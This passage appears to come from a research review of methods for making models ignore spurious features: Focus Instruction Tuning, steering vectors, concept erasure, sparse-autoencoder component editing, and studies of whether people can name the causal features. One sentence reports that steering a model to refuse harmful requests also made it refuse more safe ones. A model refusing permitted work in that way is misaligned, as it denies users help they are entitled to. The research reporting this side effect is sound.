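| Focus on the keyword and ignore the sentiment | Negative |

Write $y$ for the true label and $y_s$ for the label that the developer paired with the spurious feature's value. The target, $y_{\text{focus}}$, is $y_s$ if the instruction is to focus on the spurious feature, and $y$ in the other cases. Training minimizes

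$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{focus}} \mid x, I, I_{\text{focus}})\big],$$

where $I$ describes the task, $I_{\text{focus}}$ is the focus instruction and $x$ is the input. This is the loss of ordinary instruction tuning, except that the right answer to the same input changes with the instruction.

Suppose half of the instructions call for the answer that the keyword indicates. When a review's keyword and sentiment conflict, a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 1/2, which gives an average loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A model that follows the instruction can bring the loss close to zero.

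### Three experiments

Lamb and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. One task was to classify the sentiment of short texts, with planted keywords as the spurious feature. Another was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in that task was the genre of the text.

In both datasets, the researchers made the spurious feature independent of the label during training. The keyword therefore matches the label half the time, because there are two equally common labels, and the genre matches it a third of the time, because there are three. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images.

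It is easier to teach a model to follow the instruction when keyword and sentiment are independent. If the two agreed in 90% of the texts, a model that always followed sentiment would also be right in 90% of the cases where the instruction was to follow the keyword, so training would do little to make it distinguish the two. If they agreed in 50% of the texts, the same model would fail half of those cases.

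The tests then changed how often the spurious feature and the label agreed, so a model trained on data where genre didn't predict the label was tested on data where it predicted the label fairly well. Some tests also used genres absent from the training data.

The third experiment used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about members of social groups. A typical question might describe an older and a younger customer at a bank and ask which had trouble with the app. If the description doesn't settle it, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The core feature is the information in the description, and the spurious feature is a social characteristic, such as age, that implies the stereotyped answer. Lamb and colleagues trained the models with six such characteristics and kept three others for testing.

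Lamb and colleagues conclude that FIT steers the models successfully, including under distribution shift and with features that were not named in training. The result for the three new features is probably the most useful, because a model that had only memorized how to respond to six phrases would fail on them. It is still a fairly small step, since all nine features come from one benchmark with one style of question.

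### Obedience and correctness

In each experiment, the researchers decided beforehand which feature was core, which was spurious, and which answer each implied. A model scores well if its answer matches the instruction. If they had called genre the core feature of the inference task and the logical relation spurious, the same training could have produced an equally high score. The main difference would be that the model followed genre without an instruction.

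The experiments therefore test whether a model obeys a specification, but they can't test whether the specification is right. The twin datasets built by Lin and colleagues show the difference. A model that had learned to obey "focus on the shape and ignore the colour" perfectly would follow the instruction on every image in both datasets, but its answers would match the true label for 75% of the test images from Colored MNIST and only 10% of those from its twin.

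This is only a weak criticism of FIT as a method of control, because a user who knows whether the habitat or the bird matters can make the same model rely on that feature without retraining it. But someone has to identify the features beforehand, which Lamb and colleagues defend as a reasonable requirement.

The two synthetic datasets are also easier than most real ones. A keyword that agrees with the label half the time doesn't help predict it, so a model trained to ignore the keyword performs no worse on its training data. The features that people worry about in practice usually do predict the label. The tests at higher rates of agreement partly address this, but the model has already learned to separate the features before those tests.

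### When the named features overlap

FIT also assumes that the model can tell the named features apart. Lamb and colleagues ran into trouble on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge inference by superficial wording. HANS targets three shortcuts, each of which predicts that the second sentence follows from the first:

- Lexical overlap: every word of the second sentence appears in the first.
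- Subsequence: the second sentence appears in the first as an unbroken run of words.
- Constituent: the second sentence appears in the first as a complete grammatical unit.

Any sentence that is a subsequence of another also has complete lexical overlap with it. For example, "The judge slept" does not follow from "The lawyer near the judge slept", but it is an unbroken run of words from that sentence, so all its words appear there too. A model told to focus on either feature should wrongly answer that "The judge slept" follows, so it can't learn the difference between the two instructions from this pair.

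Two sentences can have lexical overlap without one being a subsequence of the other. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" contains all the words of "The judge thanked the lawyer", but in a different order. A subsequence always involves lexical overlap, however, so an instruction to use the subsequence while ignoring lexical overlap is hard to interpret, even for a person.

Features that ordinary users name can overlap in the same way. Someone might ask a model to ignore a job applicant's gender but consider their career history, which includes the presidency of a women's rowing club. The instruction doesn't settle whether the club counts as gender or as experience, so the user would have to say.

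### Adding or removing a direction

Someone who cannot rely on a model to follow an instruction can edit its activations. To build a steering vector, they collect examples in which a concept $C$ is present and others in which it is absent, record the activations $h$ at some layer of the model, and take the difference between the averages. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write this as

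$$s = \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=0].$$

Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha s$ strengthens the concept if $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it if $\alpha$ is negative. To erase the concept, one scales $s$ to length 1 and removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h' = h - \langle h, s\rangle\, s.$$

Subtracting twice as much reverses the concept instead of removing it.

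To see what such a direction can contain, suppose a model represents each biography by two numbers. The first is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. Half of the biographies are of women. Among the women, 80% are nurses, and among the men, 80% are professors.

The average for women is (1, 0.6) and the average for men is (−1, −0.6), so the "gender" vector is their difference, (2, 1.2). Adding it to a biography makes the person more female and also more of a nurse, by 0.6 units for every unit along the gender axis. The nursing component comes entirely from the sample, and a developer who used equal numbers of male and female nurses would get (2, 0).

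In the training data that Marks and colleagues used for their profession classifier, gender predicts profession perfectly. All the women have the same profession and none of the men do, so the gender vector and the profession vector are identical. Nobody could use that sample to remove one and keep the other. They would need examples that don't follow this pattern, and would have to know that gender and profession were the features to separate.

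### What erasure leaves behind

Removing the direction (2, 1.2) from the example leaves a single number for each biography. Up to scale, it is the profession number minus 0.6 times the gender number:

| | Nurse | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Man | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The average is now zero for both women and men, so the best straight-line prediction of gender from this number, by squared error, is a constant. Linear erasure removes a concept in this sense. LEACE, an established erasure method, is designed to do this with the smallest change to the activations. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE reduces to the simple projection above when the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations.

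But all four values in the table are different, so a nonlinear classifier could recover everyone's gender. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) make this objection to linear methods in general in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They instead use one network to compress the activation into a code and another to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept label. A penalty pushes the code to be statistically independent of the concept. Since the second network receives the person's gender separately, the code can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. The same method can also be used for steering, by giving the second network a different gender.

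On a dataset of professional biographies, this method kept more information about profession than rival methods did at the same level of gender leakage, including one that used the profession labels. It needs a gender label for every training example, and its theory assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the two are related, no method can fully erase one and fully preserve the other. In the invented sample, profession alone reveals gender 80% of the time, so erasing gender completely would also remove some information about profession. In Simai and colleagues' simulations, small departures from independence did correspondingly small harm.

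Complete erasure also commits the developer to a causal assumption, perhaps without their noticing. If the activations carry no information about gender, the model must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, which is demographic parity. But a person's profession affects what their biography contains, so by the reasoning of Veitch and colleagues the condition that fits this case would be equalized odds, which allows the overall rates to differ.

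### Choosing internal features by hand

A steering vector requires labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder avoids this requirement by learning a dictionary of components, often thousands of them, from unlabelled text. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of these components. People then try to work out what each component represents.

Marks and colleagues used such components in their procedure, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They wanted a classifier that would predict profession in a balanced set, where gender did not predict it. They judged 55 of the influential components irrelevant to the task and set those to zero. One group of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

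For comparison, they also removed the 55 components that contributed most to predicting gender, as measured on the balanced data with gender labels. SHIFT did just as well without those labels. So in this case, a person's interpretation of the components worked about as well as labelled data that separated the two features.

Gender is a favourable case because people recognize it easily in text and the researchers knew to look for it. A person might not be able to interpret a component that responded to something like the X-ray differences that Zech and colleagues at first overlooked. Some components are also hard to classify even when their meaning is clear. For example, a component that responds to the word "midwife" carries information about both profession and gender.

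More recent methods require less labour but still rely on judgement. CircuitLasso, proposed in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), fits a sparse linear classifier to the components and ranks them by their weights. A person then picks out the ones associated with gender and sets them to zero. On similar biographies, it needed fewer components than SHIFT and much less computing time, particularly for large models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) also automates the selection.

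### Labels that mislead

Interpreting components by hand works only if the interpretation predicts the effect of editing them. People usually interpret a component by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that these texts can be a poor guide to how the component affects the output.

In the language model Gemma 2, one component responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat the word "school". The text that activated another component had little to do with hair, but amplifying that component produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few components score high both for recognizing a word and for producing it. Those that recognize words are mostly in the model's early layers, and those that produce them are mostly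 in its late layers.

Arad and colleagues therefore test each component before using it. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the component, and check whether its associated words become more likely. On a steering benchmark, discarding components that failed a strict version of this test raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07. SHIFT is less exposed to this problem than most manual selection because it starts from components that have been shown to influence the classifier.

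*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives further reasons for caution. A component people can describe well may not be one the network uses. A dictionary can also split one of the network's features into several components, so someone who deletes the obvious gender component may leave others in place. The survey also cites work in which some dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, although their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

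### Effects on features that nobody named

Even when a direction is correctly identified, editing it can change other features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. If two directions of length 1 overlap with a dot product of 0.3, adding five units of one also raises the reading of the other by 1.5.

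Anthropic published an early systematic test in October 2024, using its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers measured how steering each of 29 features related to social bias and politics affected 11 types of social bias and scores on two tests of general ability. They described the results as mixed. Steering did little damage to general ability within a moderate range, roughly −5 to 5 on their scale.

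The effects on bias were harder to predict. Durmus and colleagues (2024) report in the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* that amplifying a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the overall bias score on BBQ but also lowered accuracy on the same questions. Amplifying "Gender bias awareness" raised the bias score, which is presumably the opposite of what a user who chose it by its label would have expected.

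One of their examples suggests why. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unmodified model offered versions with "he" and with "she". With the feature set to 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. With the feature set to 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. The feature may have represented the subject of gender stereotypes more than resistance to them.

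Plain instructions had side effects too. Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration, which the instructions never mentioned. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, 41% when told to support them strongly, and 51% when told to oppose abortion in general. It is hard to see how a user could have anticipated the jump between the two supportive instructions.

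These numbers describe an old model, but later studies have found similar problems. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a model steered to refuse harmful requests also refused more safe ones, and became worse at recalling facts and at reasoning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the difference was not visible in the overall scores.

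You can't tell from a single score whether an edit changed only the named feature. Goyal and Daumé (2026) propose checking three things separately: whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it keeps behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those behaviours survive a distribution shift. For a profession classifier edited to ignore gender, the related behaviour might be its accuracy on nurses and midwives, where profession and gender are most entangled. Whoever runs the check has to decide which behaviours count as related, so they need to know something about the neighbouring features as well as the one they want to remove.

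### What each method requires a person to know

The methods differ in who supplies the knowledge and when. The table includes three methods from earlier sections for comparison.

| Method | What a person must know or supply | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Focus Instruction Tuning, for the developer | The core and spurious features, and the answer that each implies for every training example | Knowledge of which feature a later user will want |
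| Focus Instruction Tuning, for the user | Which feature to use or ignore, and a name for it that the model understands | Access to the training data or the model's activations |
| Steering vector | The concept to change, examples with and without it that are otherwise alike, and a suitable strength | Labels for the task |
| Concept erasure | The concept to remove, its value in every training example, and whether predictions should be independent of it | In most cases, labels for the task |
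| SHIFT and CircuitLasso | What each influential component represents, and whether it is relevant to the task | Data in which the core and spurious features come apart |
| Worst-group training | The spurious feature and its value in every training example | The causal relation between that feature and the label |
| CACM | The unwanted attributes, their values, and how each is causally related to the label | A full causal graph |
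| IRM | A division into environments that does not affect how the label arises from its causes | The name of the spurious feature |

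## Do users know enough to name the right features?

Because all these methods need some knowledge from a person, there is an argument against relying on features that users name:

1. Whether a model should use a feature depends on where people will use the model and on what causes what.
2. Steering methods need someone to say which features to use, and do not work it out themselves.
3. The people who have to say it often don't know enough about the causes or the target distribution.
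4. A model follows a wrong instruction as readily as a right one, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

If all of this is true, steering methods move the problem of identification from the algorithm to the user without solving it. That could still be an improvement if users can solve the problem and the developer can't. Whether users can solve it depends largely on what they know, which is the part of the argument that experiments can test.

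### How much a person has to know

A user who knows that a technician put the metal marker on an X-ray can tell that it is not a sign of pneumonia, without a full causal diagram. If naming features required a full diagram, almost nobody could do it, because such diagrams are often unavailable when there are many variables (*Principles of confounder selection*). To choose a training penalty, Kaur and colleagues need to know only the type of relation between an unwanted attribute and the label. Partial knowledge of the target distribution can also be enough. In Colored MNIST, someone who knows that colour will match the label in at least 80% of cases can safely follow colour without knowing the exact rate.

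Carrying out an instruction to ignore a feature can take a little causal knowledge. The EU's highest court did not have to know why women have fewer car accidents to stop insurers from pricing by sex. But an insurer that deletes sex from its model still has to decide what to do about related features, such as annual mileage. Suppose men drive more than women, and driving more causes more accidents. Many people would let the insurer charge more for higher mileage. They would probably object if it charged more to drivers who buy a certain brand of aftershave, which predicts accidents only because it reveals the driver's sex. To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to know that driving more causes accidents and that buying the aftershave does not.

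Users need to know only a few facts about the causal structure or the target distribution, and how many depends on the instruction.

### Asking for the causal features

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) respond to a similar complaint in an appendix to the conference version of *Focus on This, Not That!* They argue that having to identify features beforehand is not a strict limitation of their method, Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT).

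One reply in the FIT paper is that looking for spurious features before releasing a model is already standard practice, and that regulators increasingly expect it. This fairly answers the charge that FIT makes unusual demands. But researchers can still miss such features, as Zech and colleagues did when they at first overlooked visible differences between X-rays from different departments.

They also reply that the list of features does not have to be complete. If a new spurious feature turns up after release, a developer can add an instruction to ignore it and does not have to retrain the model. Their experiments give this some support, since the models handled the three new social characteristics about as well as the six from training. In tests with new genres of text, models told to ignore the genre, or to focus on the logical relation between two sentences, gave the intended answer more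 than 80% of the time.

The same models did badly when told to focus on a new genre. Lamb and colleagues say they expected this, because nothing in the training data had linked that genre to a label or shown which answer it implied. Understanding a feature's name is therefore not enough to tell what the feature indicates.

This matters for the paper's most ambitious reply, which is that a user can ask for the causal features without naming any features. (The paper prints the instruction as "focus on casual", evidently a misprint.) The reply assumes that the model knows which features are causal, which is the point in question. The causal feature is shape in Colored MNIST and colour in its twin, MCOLOR, and the model can't tell from the pooled training images which dataset it has.

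FIT's training also does not teach a model to find the core feature of a task that nobody has analysed, because the developer has already named the core feature of each training task.

Beyond its fine-tuning examples, a language model has probably been trained on enough text about birds to infer that the sky behind a bird does not determine its species, so an instruction to use causal features might work well there. But the causal knowledge then comes from the model, and how far to trust it is a separate question about delegating the choice to AI. The instruction could also be the wrong one, since a diagnostic model that applied it literally would ignore symptoms, which are effects of a disease.

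FIT can at least help users find out whether a feature affects a model's output. Lamb and colleagues suggest comparing the model's behaviour when it focuses on a feature with its behaviour when it ignores the feature. A lender could do this with applicants' postcodes and see how many decisions change. But the lender has to suspect postcodes first, and then decide which set of decisions is better.

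### Spotting a feature that nobody has mentioned

A user can't tell a model to ignore a feature they have never thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour help people find such features. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. Only one of the two groups of participants heard beforehand about possible spurious signals.

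Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, scores for how much the model relied on certain concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
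|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the flawed models, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Those who had been warned clearly rejected them only when they saw concept scores. A warning without an explanation did not help, as these participants gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the sound one.

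It isn't clear that the warning made people better at using the concept scores. The sound model's median rating was one point higher than the flawed model's in both groups, and warned participants rated both models one point lower than unwarned participants did. The warning may just have made people more suspicious of models in general, which is not the same as identifying a spurious feature. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

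Concept scores also require someone to define the concepts beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. She could test for the tag if she thought of it, but the scores for ordinary clinical concepts would look much like those of a sound model. In the researchers' tests, heat maps tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not use it.

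*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations nobody knew about. It proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method detects such correlations. This measure could show that an explanation contains the information, but a person could still overlook it, as most participants in the dog-breed study apparently did.

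The study is good evidence that people miss features a model uses, but weak evidence that they don't know which features it should use. If someone had pointed out the planted signal, most participants would surely have agreed that it has nothing to do with a dog's breed.

### Asking about particular examples

People do better when asked concrete questions. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked crowdworkers to explain individual training examples instead of naming spurious features, on the premise that people can often guess at a cause missing from the data. In a heart disease dataset, for example, obesity may predict the disease well overall but poorly among smokers, who tend to be thinner and have more heart disease. Someone shown the record of an underweight patient with heart disease might suggest that the patient smokes,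 even if the dataset does not record smoking.

A program converts the written explanations into numbers, so that similar explanations get similar numbers. Training then focuses on groups of similar examples where the model makes large errors. The final model does not need explanations for new cases.

One experiment used 4,000 training images of handwritten digits. About 10% were rotated and another 10% had a part erased, while every test image was upside down. Workers answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without knowing which transformations were possible. A model trained in the ordinary way was 43% accurate on the test images, and one trained with the workers' answers was 48% accurate. A model trained with the true record of each transformation reached 52%, so the workers' answers provided more than half of the gain that the true records did. When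 the researchers shuffled the workers' answers among the images, accuracy fell to 42%.

Spotting an upside-down digit is easy, so Srivastava and colleagues also tried a harder task with records of police stops in New York. The model used officers' stated reasons for a stop to predict whether it led to an arrest. In training, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan, but all the test cases were in Brooklyn. Workers suggested what had led to each stop and its outcome, and some blamed racism by whoever had called the police. Using these suggestions raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the gain from using the true locations.

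The workers did not have to know that the model would be used in Brooklyn, or even that location mattered. They had useful knowledge that they could not have put into an instruction, which is evidence against the claim that people lack the necessary knowledge. The police result is small, though. The officers' reasons alone predicted the borough with 61.3% accuracy. Adding the workers' words raised this to 64.8%, while adding the outcome of the stop instead raised it to 65.9%. The workers had seen the outcome, so part of the gain may come from their words repeating it.

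People can also contribute their knowledge by editing examples. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised texts to fit a different label, for instance by turning a positive review into a negative one. They showed which words mattered by changing them, without having to describe a feature. Models trained on the edited texts relied less on spurious associations and did better on text from other sources. The method seemed to help with both sentiment analysis, which depends mostly on opinions, and natural language inference, which depends mostly on stated facts.

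Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples for the inference task improved generalization, but no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples. The edited examples also made models less robust on some difficult test cases. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect edits for training.

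*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that the text an editor leaves unchanged can also mislead a model. Suppose an editor turns a positive film review negative by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", but leaves the sentence "I went back to see it again the next day". That sentence now appears with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it, although it is a good sign that someone liked a film. The editor didn't mean to mark the sentence as spurious and left it alone only because the edit didn't require changing it.

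### How far experts agree about causes

Domain experts may not do better than crowdworkers, even in their own field. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on expressing and checking causal assumptions, reports that experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and that even those who don't may not understand the system well enough. It suggests helping them with what-if scenarios, which is consistent with the better results from concrete questions.

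In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to rate the causal relations between pairs of variables in a standard teaching example. The eight variables included smoking, lung cancer, tuberculosis and a recent visit to Asia. Participants read a description of each variable but did not see the correct diagram. Some gave strong answers to nearly every question, while others were sure about some pairs and unsure about the rest. Participants broadly agreed on how strong some relations were and differed widely on others.

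These ratings show how strongly people answered, not how often they were right. They are still a reason not to treat a firm instruction as a sign of knowledge, because confident people are not necessarily accurate, as Lin, Wei and colleagues note. The researchers recommend combining many people's answers, and mention a project that built a diagram of 394 variables from the judgements of roughly 100 participants. Someone instructing a language model usually has only their own judgement to rely on.

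Experts can also need a lot of time to say what they know. *Building causal models in pain research* (De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to diagram how executive functioning, a form of cognitive ability, affects whether chronic pain persists. Eight researchers had half a day of training and an hour's refresher before a workshop that took two more half days. Seven people with chronic pain attended a separate two-hour meeting, where they suggested what influenced their pain. They had no time to put the factors in order of time, so the researchers running the meeting did it for them. Which factor came first is often the best clue to what caused what, so the patients named variables but did not supply this part of the causal structure.

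When the researchers were unsure about an arrow, they kept it, because removing it would assume there is no effect, which is the stronger assumption. Telling a model to ignore a feature makes a similarly strong assumption. Someone who is unsure whether a symptom matters might do better to leave it in and let the data determine its weight, unless the target distribution is likely to be very different.

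Different sources of expertise also produce different diagrams. In *Reflection on modern methods*, diagrams based on discussions with experts shared several confounders with diagrams based on published research, but each kind included some that the other lacked. Experts can't always agree with each other either, which leaves researchers with several diagrams. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* adds that there is little guidance on how to consult experts when drawing these diagrams.

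Some apparent disagreements about causes come from unclear questions. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, describe a project in which many teams used the same football data to find out whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Some teams apparently looked for a simple association, while others asked a much harder causal question about racial bias. "Ignore gender" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean the stated gender alone or everything in a person's life that gender has influenced.

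Specialists often leave their question unclear too. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 health studies that used causal diagrams and found that only 21% stated exactly which quantity they were trying to estimate, and only 62% made a diagram available. The diagrams had 12 variables on average, which means 66 pairs to consider. Most users are unlikely to be more precise in a one-line instruction than researchers who chose to use causal diagrams.

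### Knowledge of where the model will be used

Users still have an important advantage over developers because they know their own circumstances. A nurse knows that her hospital bought a new scanner last month, and a farmer knows that his cows spend the summer on the beach. The developer may know neither fact and can't learn it from the training data. Making users responsible for facts like these makes sense, even if they know little about causal diagrams.

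There is little evidence on how well ordinary users turn this knowledge into instructions. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes a tool that lets people without technical training strengthen or weaken concepts inside a language model. Existing tools overwhelmed these users with too many features. The new one has simpler controls and shows responses side by side so that users can see what a change does. In testing, it was most valuable for creating personas for particular purposes.

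Choosing a persona is easier for users than choosing features for a diagnosis, because they can read the responses and decide whether they like the tone. They are the authority on what they like, and they need no causal knowledge to judge it. Comparing two diagnoses side by side would not help in the same way, since a patient or a busy doctor may not be able to tell which is right.

### Whether a mistake comes to light

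A user who gives a wrong instruction may be able to correct it later, and a method like FIT makes the correction easy, but the user has to notice the mistake first. Testing the model on more data like the training data can reinforce the mistake. In Colored MNIST, the model would score better on such a test when instructed to follow colour, but that instruction will fail when the colours reverse.

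Results from actual use are much more informative. After the reversal, a few labelled images would show that something is wrong. People sorting photographs or translating emails get results within minutes. A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will develop a disease within ten years would wait much longer.

Users sometimes never find out that they named the wrong feature. If a bank wrongly sets its model to count frequent changes of address against applicants, the model will reject some people who would have repaid their loans. The bank will not discover this, because it never lends to them. It can see the opposite mistake in its accounts, when people it lent to do not repay.

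High overall accuracy can also hide a large failure on a small group. A model could get every waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set wrong and still be almost 99% accurate overall. To find such a failure, someone has to check that group separately, which again requires suspecting that the background matters.

Mistakes therefore go unnoticed in some tasks but not in others. Users can start out knowing rather little if results arrive quickly and cover everyone, because they can try an instruction and then change it. They have to get the first instruction right when results are slow or missing.

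### Telling a model to ignore the hospital

A clinician might reasonably tell a pneumonia model to ignore which hospital a scan came from, because a network can identify the hospital from a metal marker or the look of the image. How well this works depends on the rate of pneumonia at each hospital, which differed greatly between Mount Sinai and the NIH in Zech and colleagues' data.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only sign of pneumonia is a cloudy patch on the lung. At every hospital, it appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so a patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by eight. Suppose also that half of the training scans come from each hospital, which makes the overall rate of pneumonia 17.7%.

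| Where the patient is | Rate of pneumonia | True chance of pneumonia, given a patch | Estimate if the model ignores the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% | 81% | 63% |
| NIH | 1.2% | 9% | 63% |
| A new hospital with an average rate | 17.7% | 63% | 63% |
| A new hospital with a low rate | 5% | 30% | 63% |

The instruction helps at the new hospital with the average rate. A model that used the look of the scan would wrongly estimate 81% if the hospital's scanner resembled Mount Sinai's and 9% if it resembled the NIH's. The model that ignores the hospital gives the right answer.

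At the two original hospitals, the instruction throws away useful information. Imagine that doctors treat anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. Out of 1,000 NIH patients, about 108 have a patch, and the model that ignores the hospital would recommend treating all of them, although only about ten have pneumonia. A model that knew the hospital would recommend treating none on the basis of the X-ray alone. (If the doctors only use the model to decide whose scan to read first, nothing is lost, since patients with a patch come first either way.)

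The instruction also does not fully solve the problem at new hospitals. The model no longer uses the look of the scan, but its estimates still reflect the average rate in the training data. At the hospital with a 5% rate, its estimates are therefore more than double the true chance.

The difference in rates might be misleading. If Mount Sinai treats sicker patients, the hospital is a real clue to a patient's condition. If its staff just record "pneumonia" more readily, a model that uses the hospital will learn their record-keeping habits, and it would be wise to ignore the hospital even at Mount Sinai. The X-rays and labels alone don't show which explanation is right, but someone who works there may well know.

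A developer who wants to build the instruction into training then has to decide what "ignore" means. Requiring the model to flag the same share of scans at each hospital would penalize it for using a genuine sign of disease, because the patch appears in 34% of Mount Sinai's scans and 11% of the NIH's. Comparing flag rates among patients with the same diagnosis would be better, since the patch is equally common among them at both hospitals.

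Even that comparison fails if the hospitals' patients differ in other ways. Kaur and colleagues give the example of more women visiting one hospital than another. If such a difference affects how the disease looks on a scan, the genuine signs vary between hospitals even among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither requirement is then correct, and the developer needs information about the patients that the clinician's instruction doesn't contain.

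The clinician could give a more useful instruction by separating the two things that "hospital" stands for. The clinician would tell the model to ignore the marker and the look of the scanner, judge how strongly the patch points to pneumonia, and combine this with the hospital's current rate of pneumonia. With a rate of 5%, the model would then give the correct estimate of 30%. The hospital can count its recent cases to find the rate, and its radiologists can judge whether pneumonia looks the same in their patients as it did in the training scans, but both tasks would be hard for a developer working elsewhere.

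## Automatic detectors and language models as the ones who name features

The clinician knew to mention the hospital, but people often can't name a feature because they have never noticed it. Software can help by searching a model's mistakes for suspicious features. Under Lin and colleagues' theorem, a detector can't determine which of these features are spurious from the pooled training data alone. A language model was also trained on text about birds and hospitals, so it has more information to use.

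### Looking for the features behind a model's errors

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, describe a detector for image classifiers that needs no labels for spurious features. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes every training image.
2. A program collects the nouns and adjectives from the captions, such as "water" or "tree branch". These are the candidate attributes.
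3. For each class and attribute, the program measures the classifier's accuracy on images of that class with the attribute, $A_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $A_{\text{without}}$.
4. It converts the gap into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma = \tanh\left|\log\frac{A_{\text{with}}}{A_{\text{without}}}\right|.$$

If a classifier recognizes 98% of the waterbirds whose captions mention water and 60% of the others, the score for water is 0.45. The method groups images with similar scores and retrains the classifier on balanced numbers from each group. It then repeats the search, because a classifier that stops using one attribute may rely more on another.

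The score measures how much the classifier depends on an attribute, not whether it should. If the classifier recognized 98% of waterbirds with a visible bill and 60% of those with their heads underwater, "bill" would also score 0.45. Zheng and colleagues treat such dependence as spurious because they assume that an attribute found in only some images of a class is not essential to the class. They give a score of zero to any attribute found in every image of the class, since it may be the object itself. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, grass would score zero, even though a warning would be most useful in that case.

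Colored MNIST shows the same limit. A classifier that follows colour is right exactly when colour matches the label, so colour gets the maximum score of 1. The classifier is right 85% of the time whether or not shape matches the label, so shape scores 0. These numbers are the same for the twin dataset, where colour is the cause, so the detector would wrongly flag colour as spurious there, as EIIL did.

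*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) uses a detector that ranks attributes by a similar accuracy gap, and reports previously unknown correlations in CLIP, a model that links images and text. But *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) found that an earlier detector, Mouli+CAD, wrongly reported no spurious attribute when the correlation was high. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) adds that methods for inferring groups in the training data still need group labels in the validation data to specify which biases to address.

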